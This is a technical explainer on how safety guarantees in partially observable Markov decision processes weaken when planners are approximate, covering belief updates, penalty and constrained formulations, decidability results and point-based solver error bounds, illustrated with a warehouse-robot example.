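# What happens to safety guarantees when planning under uncertainty is only approximate

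## What does an exact planning model promise about safety?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of acting without full knowledge of the situation. An agent takes actions that change the state of the world in partly random ways. It never sees the state itself, only observations that depend on it. Engineers use POMDPs for tasks such as robot navigation, machine maintenance and radar scheduling. Most of the theory comes from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to work on planning in artificial intelligence.

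An exact solution of a POMDP is a rule for acting that no other rule can beat in the model. It can come with a proof that the agent will rarely or never fail. But exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, so robots and other agents use approximate planners, and a proof about the exact plan may not hold for the approximate one. Whether a safety claim still holds depends on what it claims.

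### The belief and how it changes

A POMDP consists of sets of states, actions, and observations, along with three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. $Z(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states given everything it has done and observed.

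For example, a warehouse robot might have to cross a lane where forklifts drive. The state is safe when the lane is empty and hazardous when a forklift is in it. If the robot waits one second, an empty lane becomes occupied with probability 0.1, and an occupied lane stays occupied with probability 0.5. A sensor then reads "clear" or "alarm", and in either state the reading is correct with probability 0.8. Before waiting, the robot's belief assigns probability 0.25 to the hazardous state.

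The robot first predicts the probability of hazard after one second, which is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.20. It then takes a sensor reading and multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability of getting that reading in that state. For an alarm, the hazardous state gets 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 and the safe state gets 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16. Dividing by the sum gives a hazard probability of 0.5. Although the sensor is right four times in five, an alarm raises the probability only to 0.5 because a forklift was unlikely to begin with. For a clear reading, the weights are 0.04 and 0.64, and the hazard probability drops to 0.04/0.68, or about 0.059.

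This is Bayes' rule. In general, after action $a$ and observation $o$,

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)},$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

A policy is a rule that selects actions. It needs only the current belief, not the full history of actions and observations, which grows with every step. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the next observation depends only on the new state and the action. Earlier events therefore affect the future only through what they indicate about the current state, which the belief already captures. Two robots with different pasts but the same belief have the same probabilities of future outcomes under every plan. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, derives this by conditioning each step's expected cost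 on the history. The result is an average over states weighted by the belief, so the expected cost depends on the history only through the belief.

A POMDP therefore turns into a fully observed decision problem whose states are beliefs. The robot computes its belief, so the belief is not hidden. Waiting takes the warehouse robot from a belief of 0.25 to 0.5 with probability 0.32, and to 0.059 with probability 0.68. The new problem is larger, because two states have become every number between 0 and 1, and a thousand states would become a 999-dimensional space.

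The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The best achievable value satisfies Bellman's equation,

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief. An action is worth its immediate expected reward plus the value of wherever the belief goes next, averaged over observations.

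Suppose that after its reading the warehouse robot must either cross or turn back, and the task ends there. The reward is 10 for crossing an empty lane, −100 for a collision, and 0 for turning back. At hazard probability $p$, the expected reward for crossing is $10 - 110p$, so the robot should cross when $p$ is below 1/11, about 0.091. It crosses after a clear reading and turns back after an alarm. The value function, $\max(0,\, 10-110p)$, consists of two straight lines that meet at $p = 1/11$. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value function has this form over any finite horizon, because the value of each complete contingency plan is linear in the belief and the best value is the maximum over finitely many plans.

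### Four safety claims

The warehouse robot already has the simplest safety measure, a penalty for failure. If failure ends the run and nothing is discounted, an exact solution with penalty $M$ attains

$$V^*(b_0) = \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{task reward}] - M \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{failure}) \big).$$

This claim is about a total, and the failure probability is only one term in it. Just before the reading, the optimal robot's expected total is 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 2.4, and it collides in 4% of runs. It behaves the same way if the collision penalty rises from 100 to 150, and it stops crossing only when the penalty exceeds 160. The value does give a loose bound on failure. Task reward never exceeds 10, so with the penalty at 100, the collision probability is at most (10 − 2.4)/100, or 7.6%.

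A designer who wants the limit stated outright can keep harm out of the reward and give it its own account. The result is a constrained POMDP, which Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write as

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(b_0) \le \hat c .$$

Here $V_R$ is expected total reward, $V_C$ is expected total cost and $\hat c$ is the limit. Let a collision cost 1. A policy of crossing after a clear reading has an expected cost of 0.04, which is within a limit of 0.05. Under a limit of 0.02, the best policy is to flip a coin after each clear reading to decide whether to cross, which halves both the risk and the reward. Ho and colleagues note that constrained problems may require such randomisation, while an ordinary POMDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. The limit applies to the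 average at the initial belief, so a robot whose expected cost rises to 0.059 after a clear reading has not violated it.

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly. With $F$ as the set of failure states,

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi_{b_0}(\exists t : s_t \in F) \le \delta .$$

If failure can happen only once and incurs an undiscounted cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. Ho and colleagues' definition discounts costs, so the expected cost can be lower than that probability. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a policy certain to fail at step 100 has an expected discounted cost of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, which would satisfy a limit of 1%.

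The strictest claim is an almost-sure property, one that holds with probability one under the model:

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi_{b_0}(\forall t : s_t \notin F) = 1 .$$

To be almost surely safe, the warehouse robot has to turn back, because it cannot meet this requirement by collecting evidence. Even if it keeps waiting and every reading comes back clear, its hazard probability settles near 3% and never reaches zero, because the sensor may always have missed a forklift that just arrived.

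Almost-sure properties differ from the other claims in that the numbers in the belief do not matter. Fix any policy that acts on observations. Its failure probability from belief $b$ is

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi_b(\text{failure}) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits^\pi_s(\text{failure}),$$

a sum with no negative terms. It equals zero exactly when failure has probability zero from every state with $b(s) > 0$. Those states make up the belief support, and two beliefs with the same support either both admit an almost surely safe policy or both do not. Kaelbling and colleagues have a small corridor example in which the agent steps east twice without seeing the goal. Its belief over the three other squares moves from (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) to (0.10, 0.164, 0.736). For an expected-cost limit that shift could decide everything, and for an almost-sure property it changes nothing.

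The same policy has to work from every state in the support, though, because the agent cannot tell those states apart. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) gives an example with two states that look alike. With full observation, the agent could succeed from either. But one state requires an action that leads to a dead end in the other, so no policy is guaranteed to succeed from a belief that includes both.

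A model with $n$ states also has at most $2^n - 1$ supports, whereas its possible beliefs form a continuum. An algorithm can track how actions and observations turn one support into another without using probabilities. The supports where some policy can secure the property form the winning region, which engineers use to build shields that block unsafe actions.

### Every guarantee is about the model

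All four claims use probabilities that come from $T$ and $Z$. Kaelbling and colleagues state that the belief gives the true chances of being in each state because the agent computes it from a correct model. If the model is wrong, the agent can still do the calculations, but the guarantees apply to the environment the model describes, not the real one.

Suppose dirt on the lens means that the warehouse sensor detects a forklift only half the time, while the detection rate in the model is still 0.8. The robot follows the exact optimal plan for that model and crosses after clear readings. It collides in 0.5 × 0.20 = 10% of runs instead of 4%, and the plan's true value is −3.6 instead of 2.4. This is model error. Planning error occurs when the model is right but the planner returns something worse than the best policy. For example, a planner that sent the robot across after every reading would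 cause collisions in 20% of runs even with a perfect sensor model. More computing time can reduce planning error, but not the model error caused by the dirty lens.

Almost-sure properties can hold despite some model error. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, give this as a reason to study them: unlike exact success probabilities, they do not change with small numerical errors in the transition probabilities. For a requirement such as never entering a failure state, changing a transition probability from 0.8 to 0.5 does not affect the guarantee, because the same outcomes remain possible. Changing one from 0 to 0.001 can break it, because that adds a possible outcome. The guarantee therefore depends on the model including every transition that can happen. If the model has no transition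 by which a forklift enters through a closed gate, the proof offers no protection when one does.

### Why exact plans are rarely available

Exact algorithms work backwards from the last step and keep one vector for each plan that might be best for some belief about the current state. According to Krishnamurthy, one backward step can turn $N$ vectors into $U N^Y$, where $U$ is the number of actions and $Y$ the number of observations. With two actions and two observations, the number of vectors can grow from 1 to 2, 8, 128, 32,768, and then more than two billion at the fifth step. Algorithms prune vectors that are never the best, which often helps a lot, but in the worst case there are none to prune.

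Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, a class that contains NP. The fully observed version can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent limited to polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely could not, in general, carry out an optimal policy.

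Those results concern tasks of limited length. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that when length is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every problem whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Even when one of two cases is guaranteed to hold, that some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time or that every plan succeeds at most 1% of the time, no algorithm can always tell which. A general-purpose planner therefore cannot always check a chance constraint over an unlimited horizon.

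The impossibility of approximation applies only to undiscounted objectives. Discounting makes the distant future count for little, so a long enough finite plan can come arbitrarily close to optimal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, everything after step 104 adds less than 0.1 to a total that could be as high as 20. Finding such a plan may still take exponential computation or worse. And the same discounting that makes approximation possible in principle also allowed the certain failure at step 100 to satisfy a 1% limit.

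Almost-sure properties, which must hold with probability one, are more often decidable, but not always. Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008), in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, studied requirements that something happen infinitely often, such as a patrol robot returning to its charger. Whether some policy achieves this with probability one is decidable. Their method adds a final state and sends the process there with probability one half after each visit to the target. The question then becomes whether some policy reaches the final state with probability one, which an algorithm can answer by tracking the support, the set of states the process could be in. Whether some policy achieves infinitely many visits with positive probability is undecidable, even though this requirement is weaker.

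Whether a probability is positive can depend on exact numbers. Suppose a robot must complete endless rounds of a task and cannot see whether an attempt worked. Each attempt fails with probability $\lambda$, round $i$ allows $k_i$ attempts, and one failed round ends everything. The chance of carrying on forever is $\prod_i (1-\lambda^{k_i})$. If the robot schedules two rounds of one attempt, then four rounds of two, eight of three, and so on, the product stays above zero only if the sum of $(2\lambda)^j$ over all $j$ is finite, which requires $\lambda$ to be below one half. On this schedule, the robot has some chance of going on forever when $\lambda$ is 0.49 but none when it is 0.51, even though every support is identical in the two cases. Baier and colleagues built their undecidability proof on this sensitivity.

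That schedule needs a counter that grows without limit. Chatterjee and colleagues studied policies with finite memory, which is all any real controller has. Such a policy and the POMDP together form a finite random process, in which whether an event is certain or possible depends only on which transitions are possible. All the probability-one and positive-probability questions become decidable in exponential time, but questions about thresholds in between remain undecidable.

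| Requirement | With probability one | With positive probability | With probability at least λ (0 < λ < 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a target infinitely often | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Eventually stay in a target set forever | Undecidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Either requirement, finite-memory policies only | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |

Even where the problem is decidable, solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, including when the only requirement is never to enter a failure state. A model with fifty states has about $10^{15}$ possible supports, which are the sets of states that a belief can give nonzero probability.

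Restricting the model can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, September 2026) studies long-run average reward, which no algorithm can approximate for POMDPs in general. It assumes that at every step the agent has some chance, however small, of learning the exact state. Approximating the value to any precision is then EXPTIME-complete, which means that an exponential-time algorithm exists but no polynomial-time algorithm can. The paper's example is a machine with several sensors, each of which either reports its variable correctly or reports nothing. If the sensors fail independently, they occasionally all report at once, which reveals the exact state. The warehouse robot does not meet this assumption because its sensor gives wrong readings instead of missing ones, so no reading ever establishes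 the state with certainty.

Asadi and colleagues' hardness proof converts an arbitrary POMDP into a revealing one whose long-run average is 1 if some policy in the original is almost surely safe, and 0 if none is. The construction keeps returning the process to its start, so even a slight risk of failure eventually leads to failure. An approximation with an error just under one half is then enough to decide whether an almost surely safe policy exists, which is why even rough approximation is computationally hard here.

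A planner that settles for a good plan instead of the best one still can't guarantee finding it quickly on every problem. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, even for a finite horizon, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a history-dependent policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = PSPACE, which few complexity theorists expect. This is a worst-case result, and they note that fast planners may do very well on many particular POMDPs.

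## Does a nearly optimal plan have to be a nearly safe one?

A plan is ε-optimal if its value is at most some small number ε below the best achievable. Guarantees for approximate planners are usually proofs that the plan is ε-optimal. For planners that work from selected beliefs, for example, ε depends on how densely those beliefs cover the ones the agent can reach. A guarantee about value also limits the probability of failure, but the limit can be too loose to be useful.

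### From value error to failure probability

Take an undiscounted task in which failure ends the run and incurs a penalty $M$. Let $G$ be a policy's expected task reward and $p$ its failure probability, so that its value is $G - Mp$. Let $G^*$ and $p^*$ be the same quantities for an exactly optimal policy. An ε-optimal policy satisfies

$$G - Mp \;\ge\; G^* - Mp^* - \varepsilon,$$

and rearranging gives

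$$p \;\le\; p^* + \frac{\varepsilon + G - G^*}{M}.$$

With $M$ = 1,000, ε = 1 and equal task reward, the approximate policy's failure probability can exceed the exact policy's by at most 0.001. That may be good enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. But if the exact policy fails once in a billion runs, the approximate policy could fail about a million times as often and still satisfy the bound. To lower the bound to two failures in a billion runs, the planner would need an ε of 0.000001.

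The inequality permits a plan that fails once in a thousand runs, but it does not show that any solver will produce one. A plan can also lose one unit of value by taking a detour that reduces reward by one unit and adds no risk. In that case $G - G^*$ is −1, and the inequality gives $p \le p^*$. Both plans are 1-optimal, so the user cannot tell from the value guarantee alone which kind the planner has found.

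The difference in task reward can matter more than ε, because risky plans often earn more. Suppose the warehouse robot, with its collision penalty of 100, faces a hazard probability of 0.10, just above the point where crossing stops being worthwhile. The exact plan turns back and never collides. A plan that crosses earns 9 in expected task reward and incurs 10 in expected penalties, for a value of −1. This is only 1 below the optimum, but the robot collides in 10% of runs. The inequality gives the same collision probability, 0 + (1 + 9)/100 = 0.10.

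Because $M$ is in the denominator, a larger penalty tightens the bound if ε stays fixed, but ε often grows too. If a solver's error is 0.1% of the penalty, then ε is 1 at a penalty of 1,000 and 1,000 at a penalty of a million, so ε/$M$ is 0.001 in both cases. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Safe Value Functions* that very large penalties can make a problem ill-conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors cause large errors in the answer.

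### The margin between a safe action and an unsafe one

A planner chooses by comparing the scores of actions, so an error does harm only if it changes which action scores highest. Suppose the safe action's true score exceeds the unsafe action's by $D$, and each estimate is off by less than $D/2$. The safe action's estimate is then above the midpoint between the two true scores and the unsafe action's is below it, so the planner makes the same choice as it would with the true scores.

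The action gap is the difference between the scores of the best and second-best actions. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, uses it to bound the damage from errors in learned values. An error can change the choice only where the gap is at most twice the error, so the damage depends largely on how often the agent meets small gaps. When the warehouse robot's hazard probability is 0.5, turning back beats crossing by 45, so errors below 22.5 can't change its choice. At a hazard probability of 0.10, the gap is 1, and errors slightly above 0.5 can make the robot cross.

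As *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out, a planner is more likely to confuse two actions with similar values, but it loses little value when it does. The mistake can still make the plan much less safe. At a hazard probability of 0.10, the wrong choice reduces the robot's value by only 1 unit but adds a 10% chance of collision.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives a more extreme example. At every step an agent can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of falling into a bad state forever, while abstaining brings no reward. The penalty in the bad state is just large enough to make abstaining better by a small gap $g$, so an estimate that is off by $g$ can lead the agent to eat cake every time. That policy reaches the bad state with probability one, yet its value is only $g/(1-\gamma/2)$ below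 the optimum, which is 0.019 when $g$ is 0.01 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. The paper proposes a different way of updating scores that widens the gap to the same 0.019 without changing which action is best.

Small errors in value estimates can also add up to a large loss over a run. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that if every estimate is within ε of the true optimal value, the policy that always takes the action that looks best can lose up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99, a policy based on estimates accurate to within 1 can be as much as 198 below the optimum. The ε in the failure inequality is the policy's loss, so using the estimation error there instead gives a bound that is far too optimistic.

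Some designers rank safety strictly above task reward, so that any reduction in failure probability outweighs any amount of reward. Unlike a penalty, this ranking gives up the protection of the margin, because an arbitrarily small difference in failure probability can decide the choice. If one route fails once in a billion runs and another twice in a billion, the planner must choose the first, and errors of just over half a billionth in each estimate can reverse the order. When two routes are equally safe, there is no margin at all. Task reward should decide between them, but if estimation error makes one look even slightly safer, the planner chooses it without comparing rewards.

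The usual fix is to treat safety scores within some tolerance τ as equal. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove that their algorithms learn the correct policy if τ is smaller than every gap between action values, but they note that nobody can generally work out this limit in advance. For other tolerances, they show that the total for the top-priority objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below its optimum, where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1, which is large if the total is a discounted failure probability.

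Ties can also occur in the penalised value. If the warehouse robot's collision penalty is 160, the policy of crossing only after a clear reading has an expected value of 6.4 − 6.4 = 0 before the reading, the same as always turning back. Both policies are optimal, but the first collides in 4% of runs and the second never does. Even when ε is zero, the plan's safety therefore depends on how the solver breaks ties.

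### Failures far in the future

All of this becomes weaker when the planner discounts, because a penalty at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^t M$. If the failure comes at step 200, a penalty of 1,000 counts for 134 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.035 at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.95, the penalty counts for less than 1 from step 135 onwards, so a plan that is certain to fail at that stage can still be 1-optimal if it otherwise earns the same reward as an optimal plan. Even an exact planner would accept certain failure at step 200 in return for 0.04 of extra reward now.

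In the discounted version of the inequality, $p$ is the discounted failure probability, in which a failure at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$. To bound the ordinary probability of failing within $N$ steps, one has to divide the bound on $p$ by $\gamma^N$. For 200 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$, that means multiplying by about 28,500. A discounted bound of 0.001 then becomes about 28.5, which is uninformative because a probability is never above 1.

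In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) study agents that are uncertain which task they face. They define a discounted safety score over the physical state and the agent's belief together. The score is exactly the probability that no violation happens before the run stops, if the run stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.95 the stop comes after 19 steps on average, so a policy that is certain to fail at step 200 still scores 0.99996. They also define an undiscounted score, the probability of staying safe forever. They learn the discounted score because its equation has a single solution and repeated updates converge to it. The undiscounted equation does not generally guarantee this.

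A discounted failure probability is zero exactly when the ordinary one is. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the matching result for success. Discounting favours policies that reach a safe region earlier, but a policy's discounted score is positive exactly when it has some chance of getting there. Discounting therefore preserves almost-sure safety if the planner computes the zero exactly. If its scores are accurate only to 0.001, it cannot distinguish zero from 0.00004, the discounted failure probability of a policy that is certain to fail at step 200.

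Some solvers don't use discounting. The one in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024), for example, plans for the probability of reaching a target. Madani and colleagues' undecidability result still applies, so no such solver can get arbitrarily close to the true probability on every problem.

A planner that searches 20 steps ahead gives no weight to a failure at step 21, even though at γ = 0.95 a penalty of 1,000 there would still count for 341 after discounting. Planning again after every step may reveal the failure too late. Massiani and colleagues distinguish failure states from states in which nothing has failed yet but every possible continuation ends in failure. A vehicle that is heading for a wall and needs 30 steps to stop is already in such a state when a 20-step search first detects the wall. Short horizons also make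 risks look small. If the chance of failure in each 20-step stretch is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand stretches is 63%.

### The case for penalties and the case against

Penalties are popular because any solver that maximises reward can handle one without modification, and a designer who sees too many failures in simulation can raise the penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning in *Position*, but they concede that a penalty keeps everything in a single objective, fits standard training software and adds little computation.

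Theory also supports the use of penalties. Massiani and colleagues consider deterministic systems in which a doomed state leads to failure within a bounded time. They prove that any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can, with no loss of reward compared with the best safe controller. The sufficient penalty grows as $1/\gamma^{T}$, where $T$ is the longest possible delay before failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar argument with a penalty applied at every step after a failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, that penalty must exceed 0.67 if failure follows an unsafe action within 10 steps, and about 168 if it can take 100.

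When outcomes are random, the penalty must also be large enough to make up for small differences in risk. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study undiscounted, fully observed tasks and derive a penalty above which optimal policies minimise the probability of failure. This threshold is the range of the step rewards, times the longest expected duration of a run, divided by a measure of how little two policies can differ in safety. If step rewards span 1, runs last up to 50 steps on average and the smallest difference is one in a billion, the penalty must exceed 50 billion. In their experiments on a small grid with a lava square, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning.

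Penalties do worst when the designer accepts some risk. If the warehouse robot may collide in at most 2% of runs, its best policy is to flip a coin after each clear reading to decide whether to cross, and no penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. It is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 160, where every other mixture of crossing and turning back is also optimal. Massiani and colleagues, who otherwise defend penalties, conclude from a similar example that penalties alone are unsuitable for tasks with a permitted level of risk.

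A penalty can miss deterministic policies as well as randomised ones. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a search algorithm with explicit risk limits, describes a choice among three actions where no penalty singles out the one that earns the most within the limit. When the penalty is below 125, the highest-scoring action breaks the limit, and when it is above 125, the highest-scoring action gives up reward unnecessarily.

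The designer has to search for a penalty that gives an acceptable result. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) compares a planner that has an explicit cost limit with one that uses a range of penalties. The task was to find a target despite poor position information, with a cliff nearby. The planner with the explicit limit kept the average cost at 0.09, under its limit of 0.1, and earned more reward than the penalty-based planner did at a similar cost. But its search is guaranteed to satisfy the limit only as the number of simulations goes to infinity, so neither method guarantees that a plan computed from finitely many simulations will meet the limit.

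Ramirez and colleagues reported a similar advantage in 2025 on a classification task with a required average prediction of 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tried met the requirement, but a method that adjusts the penalty during training met it across a wide range of settings. They also argue that stated limits help accountability, because an auditor can check a limit and relaxing it visibly changes the specification. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning.

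### A guaranteed minimum

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) separates the two goals completely. In its guaranteed payoff optimisation, a designer sets a minimum payoff, and the planner maximises expected payoff among the policies that reach this minimum in every possible run.

Their example is a mining robot that faces one of two types of ore, the first with probability 0.9. Successful mining brings a reward of 100 one step later, and the discount factor is one half, so success at the first attempt is worth 50. Each type of ore has its own fast mining mode, which always works on that type and causes a catastrophic failure on the other. A safe mode works with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot can also take one step to identify the ore with a sensor.

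| Policy | Expected payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use the fast mode for the likelier ore | 45 | 0 |
| Try the safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

With a required minimum of 5, the second policy is best. Penalizing catastrophic failures instead would lead to a different policy. With a penalty of 100, applied one step later like the reward, the fast mode would have a value of 40 and would still be optimal. With a penalty above 150, the optimal policy is to repeat the safe mode until it works. This policy has an expected payoff of 37.5 and never fails catastrophically, but a long run of bad luck can bring the payoff arbitrarily close to zero.

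The planner enforces the minimum by tracking how much payoff it still needs. Before acting, it computes the payoff it can secure in the worst case for each belief support. With both ore types possible, this is 25, because the robot can use the sensor. An action is allowed only if its immediate reward plus the discounted secured payoff covers what is still needed. At the start the robot needs 5. If a safe attempt fails, it can still secure 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, so the attempt is allowed. Discounting doubles the requirement at each step, so after one failed attempt the robot needs 10 and may try again. After two it needs 20, which 12.5 does not cover, so it must use the sensor. Its belief about the ore is the same at all three points, so the belief alone is not enough to choose an action.

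The planner uses ordinary sampled search to look for the highest expected payoff among the allowed actions. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every run reaches the minimum however imprecisely the search approximates beliefs. The secured payoffs depend only on which states are possible, so errors in the probabilities reduce the expected payoff but not the minimum. Computing the secured payoffs takes exponential time in the worst case. In the 2017 tests, it took 184 seconds for a problem with 10,207 states, and each decision then took about 0.8 seconds. On a navigation task with traps, raising the minimum from 0 to 5,150 lowered the average payoff from about 7,137 to 6,161.

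The loss in expected reward can be much larger, because the rule treats a one-in-a-billion outcome like a common one. Any required minimum above −100 prevents the warehouse robot from crossing at any belief it can reach, so it loses its whole expected reward of 2.4. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) relaxes the requirement for fully observed problems by allowing failure up to a stated probability. In a POMDP, a planner that checks such a limit needs the actual probabilities in the belief, and errors in them can cause it to exceed the limit.

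## What do solvers that plan from selected beliefs guarantee?

Exact methods become unmanageable because the number of plans they track grows so fast. Point-based solvers avoid this growth by computing values at a finite set of chosen beliefs and generalising to the rest. Some come with a formula that bounds their error in advance. Others compute lower and upper bounds on the true value, which is usually more useful for safety.

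### Plans as vectors

An alpha vector lists the expected total reward of one contingency plan from each possible state. For the warehouse robot, crossing has the vector (10, −100), where the first number is for an empty lane and the second for an occupied one. Turning back has the vector (0, 0). A plan's value at a belief is the average of its vector's entries, weighted by the belief's probabilities. At a hazard probability of 0.25, crossing has a value of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5.

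Suppose the robot can also wait once at no cost, take a reading, and then cross or turn back. An exact backward step would build a vector for every way of assigning the two existing plans to the two readings, which makes four. A point-based backup builds only the one that is best at a chosen belief. At a hazard probability of 0.25, it goes like this:

1. The solver computes the updated belief for each reading. The hazard probability is 0.059 after a clear reading and 0.5 after an alarm.
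2. At each updated belief, it picks the existing vector with the highest value. Crossing is worth 3.5 at 0.059 and −45 at 0.5, so it picks crossing after a clear reading and turning back after an alarm.
3. It combines these choices into one vector for waiting.
4. It compares waiting with the other actions at the original belief and keeps the vector of the best one.

The formula for the third step is

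$$\alpha(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_o Z(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o(s'),$$

where $\alpha_o$ is the vector chosen for observation $o$, and $\gamma$ is 1 in this example. Starting from an empty lane, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 5.2. Starting from an occupied lane, it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = −6. The new vector is (5.2, −6), which is worth 2.4 at the chosen belief. Turning back is worth 0 there and crossing −17.5, so the solver keeps the vector for waiting.

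The solver selected this plan for a hazard probability of 0.25, but the vector gives the plan's exact value at every belief. At 0.08, for example, waiting for a reading is worth 4.3 and crossing at once is worth 1.2. Each vector belongs to a plan that the robot can carry out, so the highest vector at any belief is a lower bound on the best achievable value. The robot obtains at least that value by following that vector's plan. If the lower bound is within ε of the optimum, the policy loses at most ε, whereas a policy that relies on arbitrary value estimates can lose a multiple of the error in those estimates.

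A solver misses good plans when its set of beliefs is badly chosen. Suppose the solver performs its only backup at a hazard probability of 0.6. Even after a clear reading, the hazard probability would be 0.114, which is too high to cross, so taking a reading doesn't improve the plan. When the robot later faces a hazard probability of 0.08, it crosses at once and collides in 8% of runs. Waiting for a reading would have reduced that to 2.6%. The solver's lower bound of 1.2 is still correct, because crossing earns 1.2 on average.

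### How densely the beliefs must lie

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI) in 2003. PBVI starts with a set containing only the initial belief, then alternates between backups and expansions of the set. For each belief in the set, an expansion simulates every action and adds the resulting belief that is farthest from the set. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The set gradually spreads over the beliefs that the agent can reach.

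Let $d$ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest chosen one. After enough backups, the error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. To see why, take a reachable belief $b'$ and its nearest chosen belief $b$. Let $\alpha'$ be the best vector at $b'$ and $\alpha$ the one the solver kept for $b$. Since $\alpha$ is at least as good as $\alpha'$ at $b$, any loss at $b'$ must come from the difference between the two beliefs:

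$$(\alpha'-\alpha)\cdot b' \;\le\; (\alpha'-\alpha)\cdot(b'-b) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,d .$$

The last step holds because the total rewards of two plans can differ by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. Each backup can add an error of this size, and summing the discounted errors gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

At γ = 0.95, the error bound is $400d$ times the reward range. The warehouse robot's rewards range from −100 to 10, so its error bound is 44,000$d$. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the solver would need about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs to cover every hazard probability from 0 to 1. With three states instead of two, covering all beliefs this densely would take more than a billion. The bound is useful only if $d$ is below 0.05, since no two policies can differ in value by more than 20 × 110 = 2,200.

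A larger failure penalty doesn't help. The extra failure probability of an approximate plan is limited by ε/$M$, plus a term for any difference in task reward. If the penalty is $M$ and the highest task reward per step is $r$, the reward range is $M + r$, and the PBVI formula gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} \le 400\,d\left(1+\frac{r}{M}\right).$$

With $d$ = 0.001 and $r$ = 10, the bound is 0.44 at a penalty of 100, 0.404 at 1,000 and 0.400 at a million. Lowering it further requires a denser set of beliefs, and a bound of 0.001 would require $d$ to be about 0.0000025.

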